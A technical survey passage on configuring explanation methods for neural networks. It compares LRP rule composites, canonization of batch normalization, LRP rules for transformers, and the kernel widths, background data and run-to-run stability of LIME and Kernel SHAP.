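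In comparisons, "Deep Taylor decomposition" usually means α1β0 in the hidden layers with the zᴮ-rule or the w²-rule at the input. This version has no numerical setting to tune. For a positive score it produces no negative relevance, so it can't show evidence against the class. *Playing the network backward* points out that its hidden-layer rule is the same as Excitation Backprop. A benchmark that includes Deep Taylor decomposition, LRP with α1β0 and Excitation Backprop may therefore be testing nearly the same calculation three times.

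### Why one rule for every layer fails

Early papers applied a single LRP rule to the whole network. In a ReLU network, using the basic rule in every layer gives gradient times input, so the map contains the noise found in the gradients of deep networks, a problem known as shattered gradients. Using the ε-rule in every layer gives nearly the same map.

Using α1β0 everywhere avoids the noise, but the map then depends little on the class. Suppose an image shows a cat and a dog, and three features (fur, whiskers and snout) each have an activation of 1. If the "cat" logit is 3·fur + 2·whiskers − 2·snout and the "dog" logit is 3·fur − 2·whiskers + 2·snout, both logits equal 3.

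| Rule | Class | Fur | Whiskers | Snout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | cat | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Basic | dog | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| α1β0 | cat | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| α1β0 | dog | 1.8 | 0 | 1.2 |

The absolute differences between the two classes add up to 8 under the basic rule and 2.4 under α1β0. The α1β0 rule divides each neuron's relevance into non-negative shares that add up to 1, so the total difference between the two maps can't grow as relevance passes to lower layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show the effect on a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the α1β0 maps for the two classes highlight the same areas.

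They also note that the αβ-rule can give the whole map the wrong sign. The rule assumes positive activations, but the logit at the top may be negative, for example when the user asks about a class that the network rejects.

### The recommended composite

The usual remedy is a composite, which assigns different rules to different layers. For convolutional networks, the recommendations of Samek, Arras and colleagues and of Kohlbrenner and colleagues largely agree:

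| Part of the network | Recommended treatment | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected layers near the output | ε-rule with a small ε, or the basic rule | Keeps the classes apart |
| Convolutional layers | γ-rule, or αβ-rule with α = 1 or 2 | Suppresses the noise from many stacked layers |
| First layer | zᴮ-rule for pixels, w²-rule for unbounded values, or flat | Suits the range of the input, or smooths the map |
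| Average pooling | Same as a linear layer | It is a linear layer with equal weights |
| Batch normalization | Merge into a neighbouring layer first | The rules don't cover it |

Samek, Arras and colleagues extend the ε-rule to the topmost convolutions and keep the basic rule for the very top of the network.

The user must also choose how to redistribute relevance through max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest activation in each group. Suppose a group's activations are (3, 1, 0, 0) and its relevance is 4. In the original LRP paper, all 4 units go to the first neuron. Deep Taylor decomposition divides them in proportion to the activations, 3 to the first and 1 to the second, so the map doesn't change abruptly when a different neuron becomes the largest.

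Applying the flat rule to more layers makes the map coarser. In Kohlbrenner and colleagues' examples, a composite without the rule highlights details such as the pattern of a cat's fur. Applying it to the lowest three convolutional layers gives a smoother map, and applying it to all the convolutional layers leaves only a rough blob over the animal. The flat rule doesn't suit fully connected layers, because it would spread relevance evenly over every neuron in the layer below.

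This advice is newer than many comparisons that include LRP. In 2017, Montavon and colleagues still recommended using the Deep Taylor rules throughout the network by default, and α2β1 in the hidden layers if the maps were too diffuse. They found that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet while α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet, which suggests that the best setting depends on the network. The experiments in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) all used the ε-rule near the output, the γ-rule in the middle and the zᴮ-rule near the input. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, recommends the γ-rule for the lower convolutions. *EVO-LRP* (2025) criticises the common rule sets as heuristic and proposes finding the settings by evolutionary search instead.

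### The first measurements

Researchers judged composites by eye until Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the share of positive relevance that falls inside the annotators' box around the object. To give small objects more weight, they multiplied this share by the image area divided by the box area. A map with half its positive relevance in a box that covers a quarter of the image scores 0.5 × 4 = 2, and a uniform map always scores 1.

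One experiment used CaffeNet and about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC 2007, many of which show objects of several classes. The other used the deeper VGG-16 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each labelled with one class. A localization metric makes sense only if the network relies on the object, so the researchers first covered either the object or the background with the mean colour. Covering the object lowered the logit more, especially for small objects.

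| Method | Pascal VOC | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Composite with α2, flat first layer | 2.716 | 1.902 |
| Composite with α1 | 2.664 | 1.704 |
| Composite with α1, flat first layer | 2.598 | 1.704 |
| Composite with α2 | 2.475 | 1.797 (see below) |
| Basic rule everywhere | 2.128 | 1.347 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.943 | 1.640 |
| α2 everywhere | 1.843 | 1.702 (see below) |
| α1 everywhere | 1.486 | 1.609 |

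Whether LRP beats Guided Backprop depends on the configuration. On Pascal VOC, all four composites and the basic rule score higher than Guided Backprop, while both uniform αβ settings score lower. On ImageNet, the basic rule drops well below Guided Backprop, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute to the greater depth of VGG-16. LRP with uniform α1 scores lower than Guided Backprop in both experiments, so a comparison using only that setting could have concluded that LRP is the worse method.

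For ImageNet, the published table lists uniform α2 twice, at 1.797 and 1.702, and has no row for the composite with α2 and no flat layer. The 1.797 score probably belongs to that missing composite, because otherwise a uniform rule would beat two of the composites, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Even with this correction, uniform α2 is only 0.002 behind the composites with α1. Composites therefore have a clear advantage on Pascal VOC, but on ImageNet their advantage depends on α.

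The ranking also depends on the weighting for object size. Without it, Guided Backprop scores 0.710 on ImageNet and the composites with α1 get 0.690, reversing their order. The best composite still leads narrowly, at 0.714.

Several members of the team had helped develop LRP, and the study compared seven versions of it with one of Guided Backprop. This doesn't affect the comparison among the LRP versions, which was the study's purpose. But the study is weaker evidence that LRP is better than other methods, particularly because it used no faithfulness metric.

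### Canonization

Like Guided Backprop, LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Batch normalization is a common cause. This layer subtracts a stored mean μ from its input, divides by a stored standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift t. After training, all four numbers are fixed. The layer can therefore merge with a preceding linear or convolutional layer with weights w and bias b:

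new weights = (g/s)·w and new bias = (g/s)·(b − μ) + t.

The merged network makes the same predictions and has the same gradients as the original. Rewriting a network this way before running LRP is called canonization.

Merging batch normalization with the layer before it can change which inputs receive relevance. For example, a layer might add the contributions 4, 2 and −1 to get 5, which batch normalization with μ = 8, s = 1, g = −1 and t = 0 turns into 3. If α1β0 treats the two layers separately, the 5 counts as a negative contribution to the normalized value, so none of the three inputs receives any relevance. After the merge, the contributions are −4, −2 and 1, with a bias of 8. Only the third input now contributes positively, so it receives all 3 units of relevance, provided that the bias takes no share.

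The treatment of the bias is a separate setting. In the formulas of Samek, Arras and colleagues, the bias absorbs part of the relevance, so the third input in this case would receive only a ninth of the relevance. The sample code by Montavon and colleagues sets the bias to 0.

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) presents canonizations for several architectures. In VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, batch normalization directly follows a convolution, so the formula above is enough. In DenseNet, a ReLU between the normalization and the next convolution prevents the merge, so Pahde and colleagues swap the ReLU and the normalization. For a positive scale, the original ReLU outputs 0 whenever the unnormalized value is below some threshold. A modified ReLU placed before the normalization has the same effect if it raises all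 lower values to that threshold. The normalization can then merge with the convolution.

The table gives faithfulness scores before and after canonization for Excitation Backprop and two LRP composites, α2β1 and ε+, tested on up to 640 images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. Each score is the average drop in the model's output as blurred patches replace the regions with the highest attribution, so higher is better.

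| Network | Excitation Backprop | α2β1 | ε+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |

DenseNet benefits most from canonization, and its maps also become much less sensitive to small changes in the image. For VGG and ResNet, this sensitivity hardly changes, though localization scores improve. On EfficientNet, α2β1 has the highest score of the three LRP settings before canonization and the lowest after it. Pahde and colleagues conclude that α2β1 is a poor choice for EfficientNet. They also searched over values of γ for different groups of layers. A paper that compares LRP settings on a network with batch normalization layers has to state whether it merged those layers first.

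### Transformers

Most of this advice dates from when image classifiers were convolutional networks with ReLUs. Transformers, which now dominate language processing and are common in vision, contain parts that the older rules don't cover. An attention layer multiplies a matrix of attention weights A by a matrix of values V, and both depend on the input. Layer normalization divides by a standard deviation that it recomputes for every token (a word fragment or an image patch), so it can't be merged into a neighbouring layer as batch normalization can.

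LRP handles attention in two main ways. The more conservative one, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights A as constant and sends all the relevance through the values V. *AttnLRP* (2024) introduced rules that also send relevance through A. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains that these rules split the relevance equally between A and V, and that A's half continues back through the softmax. For example, if an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 and the product has a relevance of 2, CP-LRP assigns 2 to the value, while AttnLRP assigns 1 to the value and 1 to the weight. AttnLRP can therefore credit a word for directing attention to another word, which CP-LRP can't.

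The equal split breaks implementation invariance, because the relevance each factor gets depends on how the code groups the multiplication. Take the product 2·2·2, which equals 8 under any grouping. If the code computes (2·2)·2, the third factor gets 4 and the others get 2 each. If it computes 2·(2·2), the first factor gets 4. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* makes this objection to AttnLRP and uses CP-LRP as the alternative.

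Other recent work fills gaps in the rules. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier versions for transformers ignored the positional encoding, which represents token order, and so failed to conserve relevance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for elementary tensor operations, so any layer composed of those operations can be handled without a new rule. *RelP* (2025), which uses LRP to trace circuits inside language models, holds the attention weights constant. For linear layers, it recommends the ε-rule to reduce noise and the γ-rule to emphasise positive contributions.

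*HiLRP* (2026) gives a complete recipe for vision transformers. It passes relevance unchanged through layer normalization and GELU, the usual activation function in transformers. It uses CP-LRP for attention and the γ-rule with γ = 0.25 for all linear and convolutional layers. It also reports that if the software fails to replace the ordinary derivative of a normalization layer, the relevances of each token add up to exactly zero and no error message appears. This happens because multiplying all of a token's features by the same number leaves the normalized result unchanged, so the products of each feature and its derivative must sum to 0. The error can arise with timm, a library of image models, because some of its normalization layers bypass a replacement made in the parent class. The *HiLRP* code therefore stops if any normalization layer runs without its rule.

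Choosing γ is harder for these networks than for ReLU networks. After a ReLU, a neuron has relevance only if its contributions and bias add up to more than zero. GELU lets some negative signals through, so a neuron with the contributions 1 and −3 can have relevance too. The denominator of the γ-rule is then (1 + γ) − 3, which is zero at γ = 2. With a relevance of 1, the rule gives these results:

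| γ | Input with z = 1 | Input with z = −3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | −0.71 | 1.71 |
| 1.9 | −29 | 30 |
| 10 | 1.38 | −0.38 |
| 1000 | 1.003 | −0.003 |

Every row adds up to 1, so a check that relevance is conserved would find nothing wrong, even at γ = 1.9.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2026) study this problem in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. Their bounds on the relevances hold if, for every neuron with any positive contributions, the sum of those contributions is greater than the total size of the negative ones divided by √γ. In the example, that means 1 > 3/√γ, or γ > 9. In the 2025 preprint's experiments, they didn't check whether real networks meet this condition.

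The supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports faithfulness tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and the transformer SwinV2-Tiny. Faithfulness got worse when γ was too low or when β in the αβ-rule was too high. In an example for SwinV2-Tiny, γ = 10 is too low and γ = 1000 is appropriate. The supplement also shows an automatically tuned version of γ, called "lifted" γ, which works with a nominal value of 10.

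A low γ can also make the maps unstable. The researchers averaged LRP maps over 25 noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does with gradients, and measured the distance between two such averages. On EfficientNet-V2-S with γ = 100, after all maps were rescaled to the same length, the distance was about five times as large for LRP as for the squared gradient, but smaller for the lifted version than for the gradient. The 2025 preprint had reported much more stable maps for the ordinary γ-rule at the same nominal setting. Without rescaling, the gradient's distance was 1,490 times LRP's in the preprint and 0.2 times LRP's in the supplement.

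The γ = 1000 of this example is 4,000 times the value in *HiLRP*, but the networks and the criteria for choosing γ differ. *HiLRP* treats γ as a trade-off between a clean map and a balance of positive and negative relevance, because relevance is conserved at any value of γ. The formulas also differ slightly. *HiLRP* applies the factor 1 + γ to positive weights, while Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan apply it to positive contributions. The two are identical after a ReLU, but not when activations are negative. For example, an activation of −2 and a weight of 3 give a contribution of −6. With γ = 1, the first formula doubles it to −12, while the second leaves it unchanged. If activations can be negative, a γ value copied from one paper therefore has a different effect in software that uses the other formula.

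## How are LIME and SHAP run, and why do repeated runs differ?

LIME and SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs, so their users don't have to pick a rule for each layer, as users of LRP do. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) shows that every method that works by removing features, including LIME and SHAP, satisfies implementation invariance. The user still has to choose how to remove a feature and how many altered inputs to try. Most implementations draw the altered inputs at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different attributions.

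### LIME on an image

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016, along with a Python package. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, describe what the package does with an image by default:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels that are close in both colour and position.
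2. Make 1,000 altered copies of the image. For each copy, flip a coin for every superpixel to decide whether it stays.
3. Fill the superpixels that don't stay with their own mean colour.
4. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the chosen class.
5. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original. The default is cosine distance with a kernel width of 0.25.
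6. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from the superpixels present. The default is ridge regression, which adds a penalty (here 1) times the sum of the squared coefficients to the weighted squared error.

The usual picture highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients and leaves out the negative ones.

The division into superpixels affects the size of the coefficients as well as the sharpness of the map. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that with a very wide kernel, a superpixel's coefficient approaches twice the difference between the average output when it is present and the average output overall. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a dog's whole face is visible and 0 otherwise. If quickshift cuts the face into two pieces, the classifier outputs 1 for a quarter of all copies and for half of those that keep a given piece, so each piece gets 2·(1/2 − 1/4) =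 1/2. If quickshift cuts the face into four, each piece gets 2·(1/8 − 1/16) = 1/8. The face's total attribution drops from 1 to 1/2, and the smaller coefficients are harder to tell apart from sampling noise.

Filling a superpixel with its mean colour removes its texture but keeps its colour. A uniformly black superpixel therefore looks the same after being filled, and gets a coefficient near zero even if the classifier relies on it. Integrated gradients with a black reference point has the same problem. Garreau and Mardaoui found that for smooth models, a superpixel's LIME coefficient is close to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. LIME's `hide_color` argument, described only as "TODO" in the package's API reference, lets the user choose a fixed replacement colour instead.

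The package takes a function that returns probabilities. LRP normally starts from the logit, so the two methods explain different target scores when run in the usual way.

For tables, such as loan applications, the defaults are quite different:

| Setting | Images | Tables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features | Superpixels | Columns, with continuous values grouped into quartiles |
| Altered inputs | 1,000 | 5,000 |
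| New values | Mean colour of the superpixel | Random draws based on the training data |
| Distance | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 0.25 | 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns |
| Linear model | Ridge regression | Ridge regression |
| Features in the result | All, with five highlighted | 10 |

For numerical columns, the package draws from a normal distribution centred on the training data's mean by default, or optionally on the input being explained.

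Image runs also use two random seeds, one for the segmentation and one for everything else. A user who fixes only the segmentation seed gets the same superpixels each time but normally a new set of masks.

### What the 0.25 means

The weight in step 5 is exp(−D²/2ν²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and ν is the kernel width. For a copy that keeps a fraction q of the superpixels, the cosine distance is D = 1 − √q.

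The image default of 0.25 is the kernel width ν, which the formula squares, though papers disagree on whether it is ν or ν². The LIME package's API reference lists the default as `kernel_width=0.25`, and Garreau and Mardaoui give the formula above with ν = 0.25. The documentation of VisuaLIME, a reimplementation, also gives a width of 0.25 "as in the original LIME implementation". DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries*, which builds on the LIME package, computes the square root of exp(−D²/width²), which is the same formula.

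A copy that keeps half of the superpixels has D = 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.293. Its weight is 0.50 at a width of 0.25. If 0.25 were the square of the width, the width would be 0.5 and the weight would be 0.84.

| Superpixels kept | Weight at ν = 0.1 | Weight at ν = 0.25 | Weight at ν = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

Part of the confusion goes back to the 2016 paper. Its formula, as quoted in the study notes *understanding lime*, is exp(−D²/σ²), without the 2 and with Euclidean rather than cosine distance for images. Other papers print different versions. For example, *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) uses exp(−D²/kw), where kw isn't squared. Setting kw = 0.3 there corresponds to ν = √(0.3/2) ≈ 0.39 in the package, so a reported width can be reproduced only if its formula and distance are also given.

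At the default width, LIME for images is also less local than its name suggests. Each superpixel is kept or erased by a coin flip, so for an image with 72 superpixels, about 95% of the copies keep between 38% and 62% of them. These copies have weights from 0.31 to 0.70, so the linear model mostly describes how the classifier behaves on images with about half their superpixels erased. At ν = 0.1, the same copies would have weights from 0.0006 to 0.10, and a small minority of them would determine the fit.

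### The Shapley value

SHAP divides among the input's features the difference between the model's output for that input and its output with all features absent. Each feature's share is its Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features.

Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), and let 0 stand for an absent feature. The output is 0 with no features, 1 with only x₁, 2 with only x₂ and 7 with both.

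| Order | Change from x₁ | Change from x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ first | 1 | 6 |
| x₂ first | 5 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 4 |

The two values add up to 7. Each feature gets half of the 4 points that the model gives only when both are present.

Kernel SHAP gets the same numbers from LIME's regression with different weights. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, give the weight of a subset with k of the d features present as

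(d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k)),

where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size. The denominator is zero for the empty and the full subset, so their weight is infinite, and the linear model has to match the output exactly at both. In the example, this means an intercept of 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 7, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the coefficients. The two remaining subsets have equal weight, so the regression minimises (1 − φ₁)² + (2 − φ₂)². Substituting φ₂ = 7 − φ₁ gives (1 − φ₁)² + (φ₁ − 5)², which is smallest at φ₁ = 3. So φ₂ = 4, as before.

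These weights are very different from LIME's. With ten features, they are:

| Features present | LIME (cosine, ν = 0.25) | Kernel SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.1 |

Only the ratios within a column matter. LIME gives more weight to inputs that resemble the original, while Kernel SHAP gives equal weight to an input with one feature present and an input with one feature missing. Kernel SHAP has no kernel width to choose, because a different weighting would generally not give Shapley values.

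### Kernel SHAP's settings

Kernel SHAP users choose the number of subsets, the background data and the regularization. In the shap package, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee released with their 2017 paper on the method, the default number of subsets is 2d + 2,048, where d is the number of features. A table with 30 columns has about a billion subsets, and the default is 2,108. With 11 or fewer features, the default covers every subset, so there is no sampling error. The model runs on each subset once per background row, so 2,108 subsets and 100 background rows require 210,800 model evaluations.

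Kernel SHAP has no default background data, so the user must supply it. The default regularization depends on the package version. Older releases applied a lasso, a regression that sets some coefficients to exactly zero, when they had sampled less than 20% of the subsets. Newer releases use the lasso to keep ten features. With 30 columns, the newer default gives 20 of them an attribution of zero, so a deletion test has no basis for ordering those 20, even though some may well have small but nonzero Shapley values.

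### Why background data is different from sample size

More samples bring the estimate closer to the exact Shapley value, but that exact value depends on the background data. In the two-feature example, x₁ contributes 1 in one order and 5 in the other, so its exact value is 3. An estimate from n random orders has a standard error of 2/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 orders and 0.02 for 10,000. If the background value of x₂ is 1 instead of 0, adding x₂ changes nothing and adding x₁ always raises the output from 2 to 7. The exact values are then 5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With the original background, the estimate for x₁ would still approach 3 however many samples were taken.

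A different background can reverse an attribution's sign. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its background average. Suppose a loan model adds income (in thousands) to twice the years in the current job, and an applicant earns 60 and has been in the job for 4 years. Income then gets a positive attribution if the background average is below 60 and a negative one if it is above 60, and the same holds for years in the job around 4.

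| Background data | Average income | Average years | Attribution of income | Attribution of years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 40 | 8 | +20 | −8 |
| Approved applicants | 70 | 3 | −10 | +2 |

Both rows are exact. The first explains why the applicant scores 12 points above the average applicant, and the second explains why the applicant scores 8 points below the average approved applicant.

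Background data can also add random error if the user draws it from a larger dataset. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20, the average income of 100 randomly chosen rows has a standard error of 2, and so does the attribution of income. Using more background rows reduces this error, but sampling more subsets doesn't.

Lin and colleagues distinguish three ways to fill in absent features: use a single baseline input, draw values from the data regardless of the present features (the marginal distribution), or draw values that fit the present features (the conditional distribution). Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two features are always equal in the data and average 0. At the input (1, 1), the marginal approach gives x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₂ an attribution of 0. Under the conditional approach, knowing either feature reveals the other, so each gets ½.

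The marginal result better describes what the model computes, but it relies on inputs such as (1, 0) that never occur. Lin and colleagues point out that two models can agree on all realistic data and still get different attributions because they behave differently on impossible inputs. The conditional approach avoids this problem but is harder to estimate. If a comparison lists only "SHAP", readers can't tell which of these quantities it measured.

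### How much repeated runs differ

Real models aren't additive in the superpixels, and the part that LIME's linear model can't fit acts like noise. If a model were exactly additive, LIME without a penalty would give the same coefficients in every run, given enough copies to fit them. For coin-flip masks with equal weights, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly 2s/√n, where n is the number of copies and s is the typical gap between the classifier's output and the linear model. With s = 0.2 and 1,000 copies, this is about 0.013. If a probability near 1 were spread evenly over 72 superpixels, each would get about 0.014, so the error would be almost as large as the attributions. The few superpixels with large effects would stand out, but the order of the rest would be mostly random.

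Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, ran LIME three times on a photograph that the network Inception V3 had classified as a Bernese mountain dog. With only 100 samples, about as many as they could run in 20 seconds, the three maps were visibly inconsistent. For tabular data, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, warn that a feature may even count for a prediction in one run and against it in the next.

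Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on a single case from a breast cancer dataset. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Each run selected five of the 30 features using 1,000 samples, a fifth of the package's default for tabular data. Only three features appeared in all 100 runs, and their order varied. They also selected features with a lasso, which they say makes false selections more likely. The experiment therefore shows how unstable LIME can be at a plausible setting, but the package's defaults might give more stable results.

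### S-LIME

S-LIME increases the number of samples until the selected features are unlikely to change. The lasso adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most strongly correlated with what the linear model hasn't yet accounted for. At each step, S-LIME compares the two best candidates and tests whether the same one would probably be chosen again with new samples. If the test is inconclusive, S-LIME calculates how many samples would be needed and starts again with that number.

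The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Suppose the test requires the gap between the candidates to be 1.645 standard errors, and with 1,000 samples it is only 0.5. The number of samples then has to grow by a factor of (1.645/0.5)² ≈ 10.8, to about 10,800. If the gap were half as large, the test would need four times as many samples.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang measured agreement between runs with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of five features with three in common score 3/7, or 0.43. They averaged the index over all pairs of 20 runs, for the breast cancer case and for a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 time points:

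| Features selected | LIME, breast cancer | S-LIME, breast cancer | LIME, sepsis | S-LIME, sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| First 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| First 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| First 4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| First 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

The sepsis columns are for the first of two patients. LIME had 1,000 samples to choose among 600 features, while S-LIME could use up to 100,000. Much of the improvement therefore comes from using more samples. S-LIME's advantage is that it draws the extra samples only where the choice between features is close.

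When two features matter equally, no number of samples will separate them, so S-LIME needs an upper limit. With the limit of 10,000 in the breast cancer experiment, it was still unclear which of two features ranked fifth. The test deals only with sampling error. It doesn't help choose the kernel width, and a perfectly repeatable linear model can still describe the network poorly. Zhou, Hooker and Wang themselves doubt that a few linear terms can approximate a recurrent network well.

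### OptiLIME and the ridge penalty

Visani and colleagues show that choosing the kernel width involves a trade-off between stability and fit. A wider kernel gives weight to more varied samples, which makes the coefficients more stable, but a straight line fits a curved function less well over a larger region. They measured fit with R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the linear model accounts for. On a toy function with one input, R² fell as the kernel widened, while agreement between repeated runs rose.

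With OptiLIME, the user sets a target for R², and a search finds the widest kernel that reaches it. For a target of 0.9 on the toy function, the search tried 20 random widths and then refined them in 40 more steps. Stadler and colleagues say the approach takes a lot of computation because each explanation needs many LIME runs.

The choice of 0.9 is still a judgement, and OptiLIME doesn't reduce the variation at any given width. It can also assign different widths to different inputs. In a model of mortality risk, Visani and colleagues found that an extra year of age added 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The search had chosen a somewhat wider kernel for the older person, so part of the difference may come from the kernel width.

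Visani and colleagues also argue against the ridge penalty, because ridge regression is useful for noisy data, but a model's outputs contain no noise and the penalty only pulls the coefficients towards zero. Garreau and Mardaoui treat the default penalty as negligible. Both can be right, because the penalty's effect depends on how the masks are weighted. For uncorrelated features, a penalty of 1 multiplies each coefficient by S/(S + 1), where S is the weighted sum of the feature's squared deviations from its mean. With 1,000 coin-flip masks and an average weight of 0.5, S is 1,000 · 0.5 · 0.25 = 125, and the coefficients shrink by less than 1%. If the average weight is 0.001, S is 0.25 and they shrink by 80%.

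### GLIME

Tan and colleagues blame small weights for much of LIME's instability. In one example, two runs with 16,384 samples each had a Jaccard index below 0.4. They compute each sample's weight as exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the Euclidean distance and σ = 0.25. For an image with 20 superpixels, a copy that keeps half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and a copy that lacks just one has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. Only about one random copy in 50,000 keeps at least 19 superpixels. Nearly all the samples therefore have almost no effect on the fit, and the ridge penalty dominates it.

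Tan and colleagues solve this by sampling nearby copies more often, instead of sampling uniformly and then giving distant copies less weight. GLIME-Binomial keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and weights all copies equally. They prove that this converges to the same result as LIME with far fewer samples.

Better sampling doesn't help when the width is too small, though. At σ = 1, a superpixel is kept with a probability of 73%, but at σ = 0.25 it is removed only about once in nine million draws, so practically every altered copy is identical to the original image. The extreme weights also depend on the distance. With the package's cosine distance and formula, the copy that keeps half its superpixels has a weight of 0.50, so this explanation applies much more to the kernel in the 2016 paper than to the package's default.

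Other versions of GLIME don't use the coin-flip masks. One adds Gaussian noise to the image instead, so the explanation doesn't depend on the replacement colour. But the user has to choose the noise distribution, and as with SmoothGrad, changing the noise level changes the region over which the explanation describes the model's behaviour.

### Prior knowledge and better-chosen samples

BayLIME combines LIME's estimate of each coefficient with a prior estimate. In a simplified case with one feature, the result is a weighted average in which the prior counts as λ samples and the new data as αwn, where n is the number of samples, w their weight and α their precision. If λ and αwn are both 50, the prior gets half the weight, and random variation between runs is half as large. The kernel width also has less effect, because the prior doesn't depend on it.

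A good prior for BayLIME is hard to find, and a wrong one makes the explanation consistently wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest taking the prior from explanations of similar inputs or from other attribution methods. If it comes from another method, BayLIME's score partly reflects how good that method is, so the two aren't independent in a comparison.

*Green LIME* replaces random sampling with optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing the most informative measurements. Stadler and colleagues use it to get comparable explanations from fewer model evaluations. The user still has to choose the kernel width, which Stadler and colleagues consider difficult or even impossible to do well when the shape of the model is unknown.

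### Fifty runs per data point

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) compared the stability of LIME, SHAP and DiCE (a method based on counterfactual examples) with that of random scores. They used four tabular datasets and ran each method 50 times on each of 50 data points, giving LIME and SHAP the same background data and number of samples.

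For each feature, they estimated the distribution of its attributions over the 50 runs. They then counted how many of the top features had distributions separate from each other, meaning a distance of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If this holds for the first four features but not the fifth, the stability score is 4. The table gives results for random forests, as the share of data points on which one method scored at least as high as the other. Ties count for both methods, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

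| Dataset | SHAP at least as stable as LIME | LIME at least as stable as SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Churn | 100% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% |
| Heart disease | 74% | 36% |
| Mobile phones | 96% | 16% |

On the churn and diabetes data, SHAP's attributions were practically identical in every run. One likely reason is that eight features have only 256 subsets, so Kernel SHAP can evaluate all of them, while LIME keeps drawing new values for numerical columns and can't exhaust the possibilities. Giving both methods the same number of samples therefore doesn't give them the same chance of a stable result. SHAP's stability here also depends on keeping the background data fixed. A user who drew new background rows would see more variation.

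Conti and colleagues stress that their score doesn't measure faithfulness. A method that always returned the same arbitrary but distinct numbers would be perfectly stable, while a faithful method would score poorly when several features matter about equally to the model.

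## Do the toolboxes agree on what the default is?

Most researchers run attribution methods from a software library, which uses its own default for any setting they leave out. These defaults differ between libraries, so "SmoothGrad with default settings" can mean several different calculations.

### The main libraries

The LRP Toolbox is one of the oldest. It offers a wide range of recommended LRP rules for Caffe, Matlab and Python, according to *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021). Caffe, a deep-learning framework, has largely fallen out of use, and the Matlab and Python versions need networks in the toolbox's own format.

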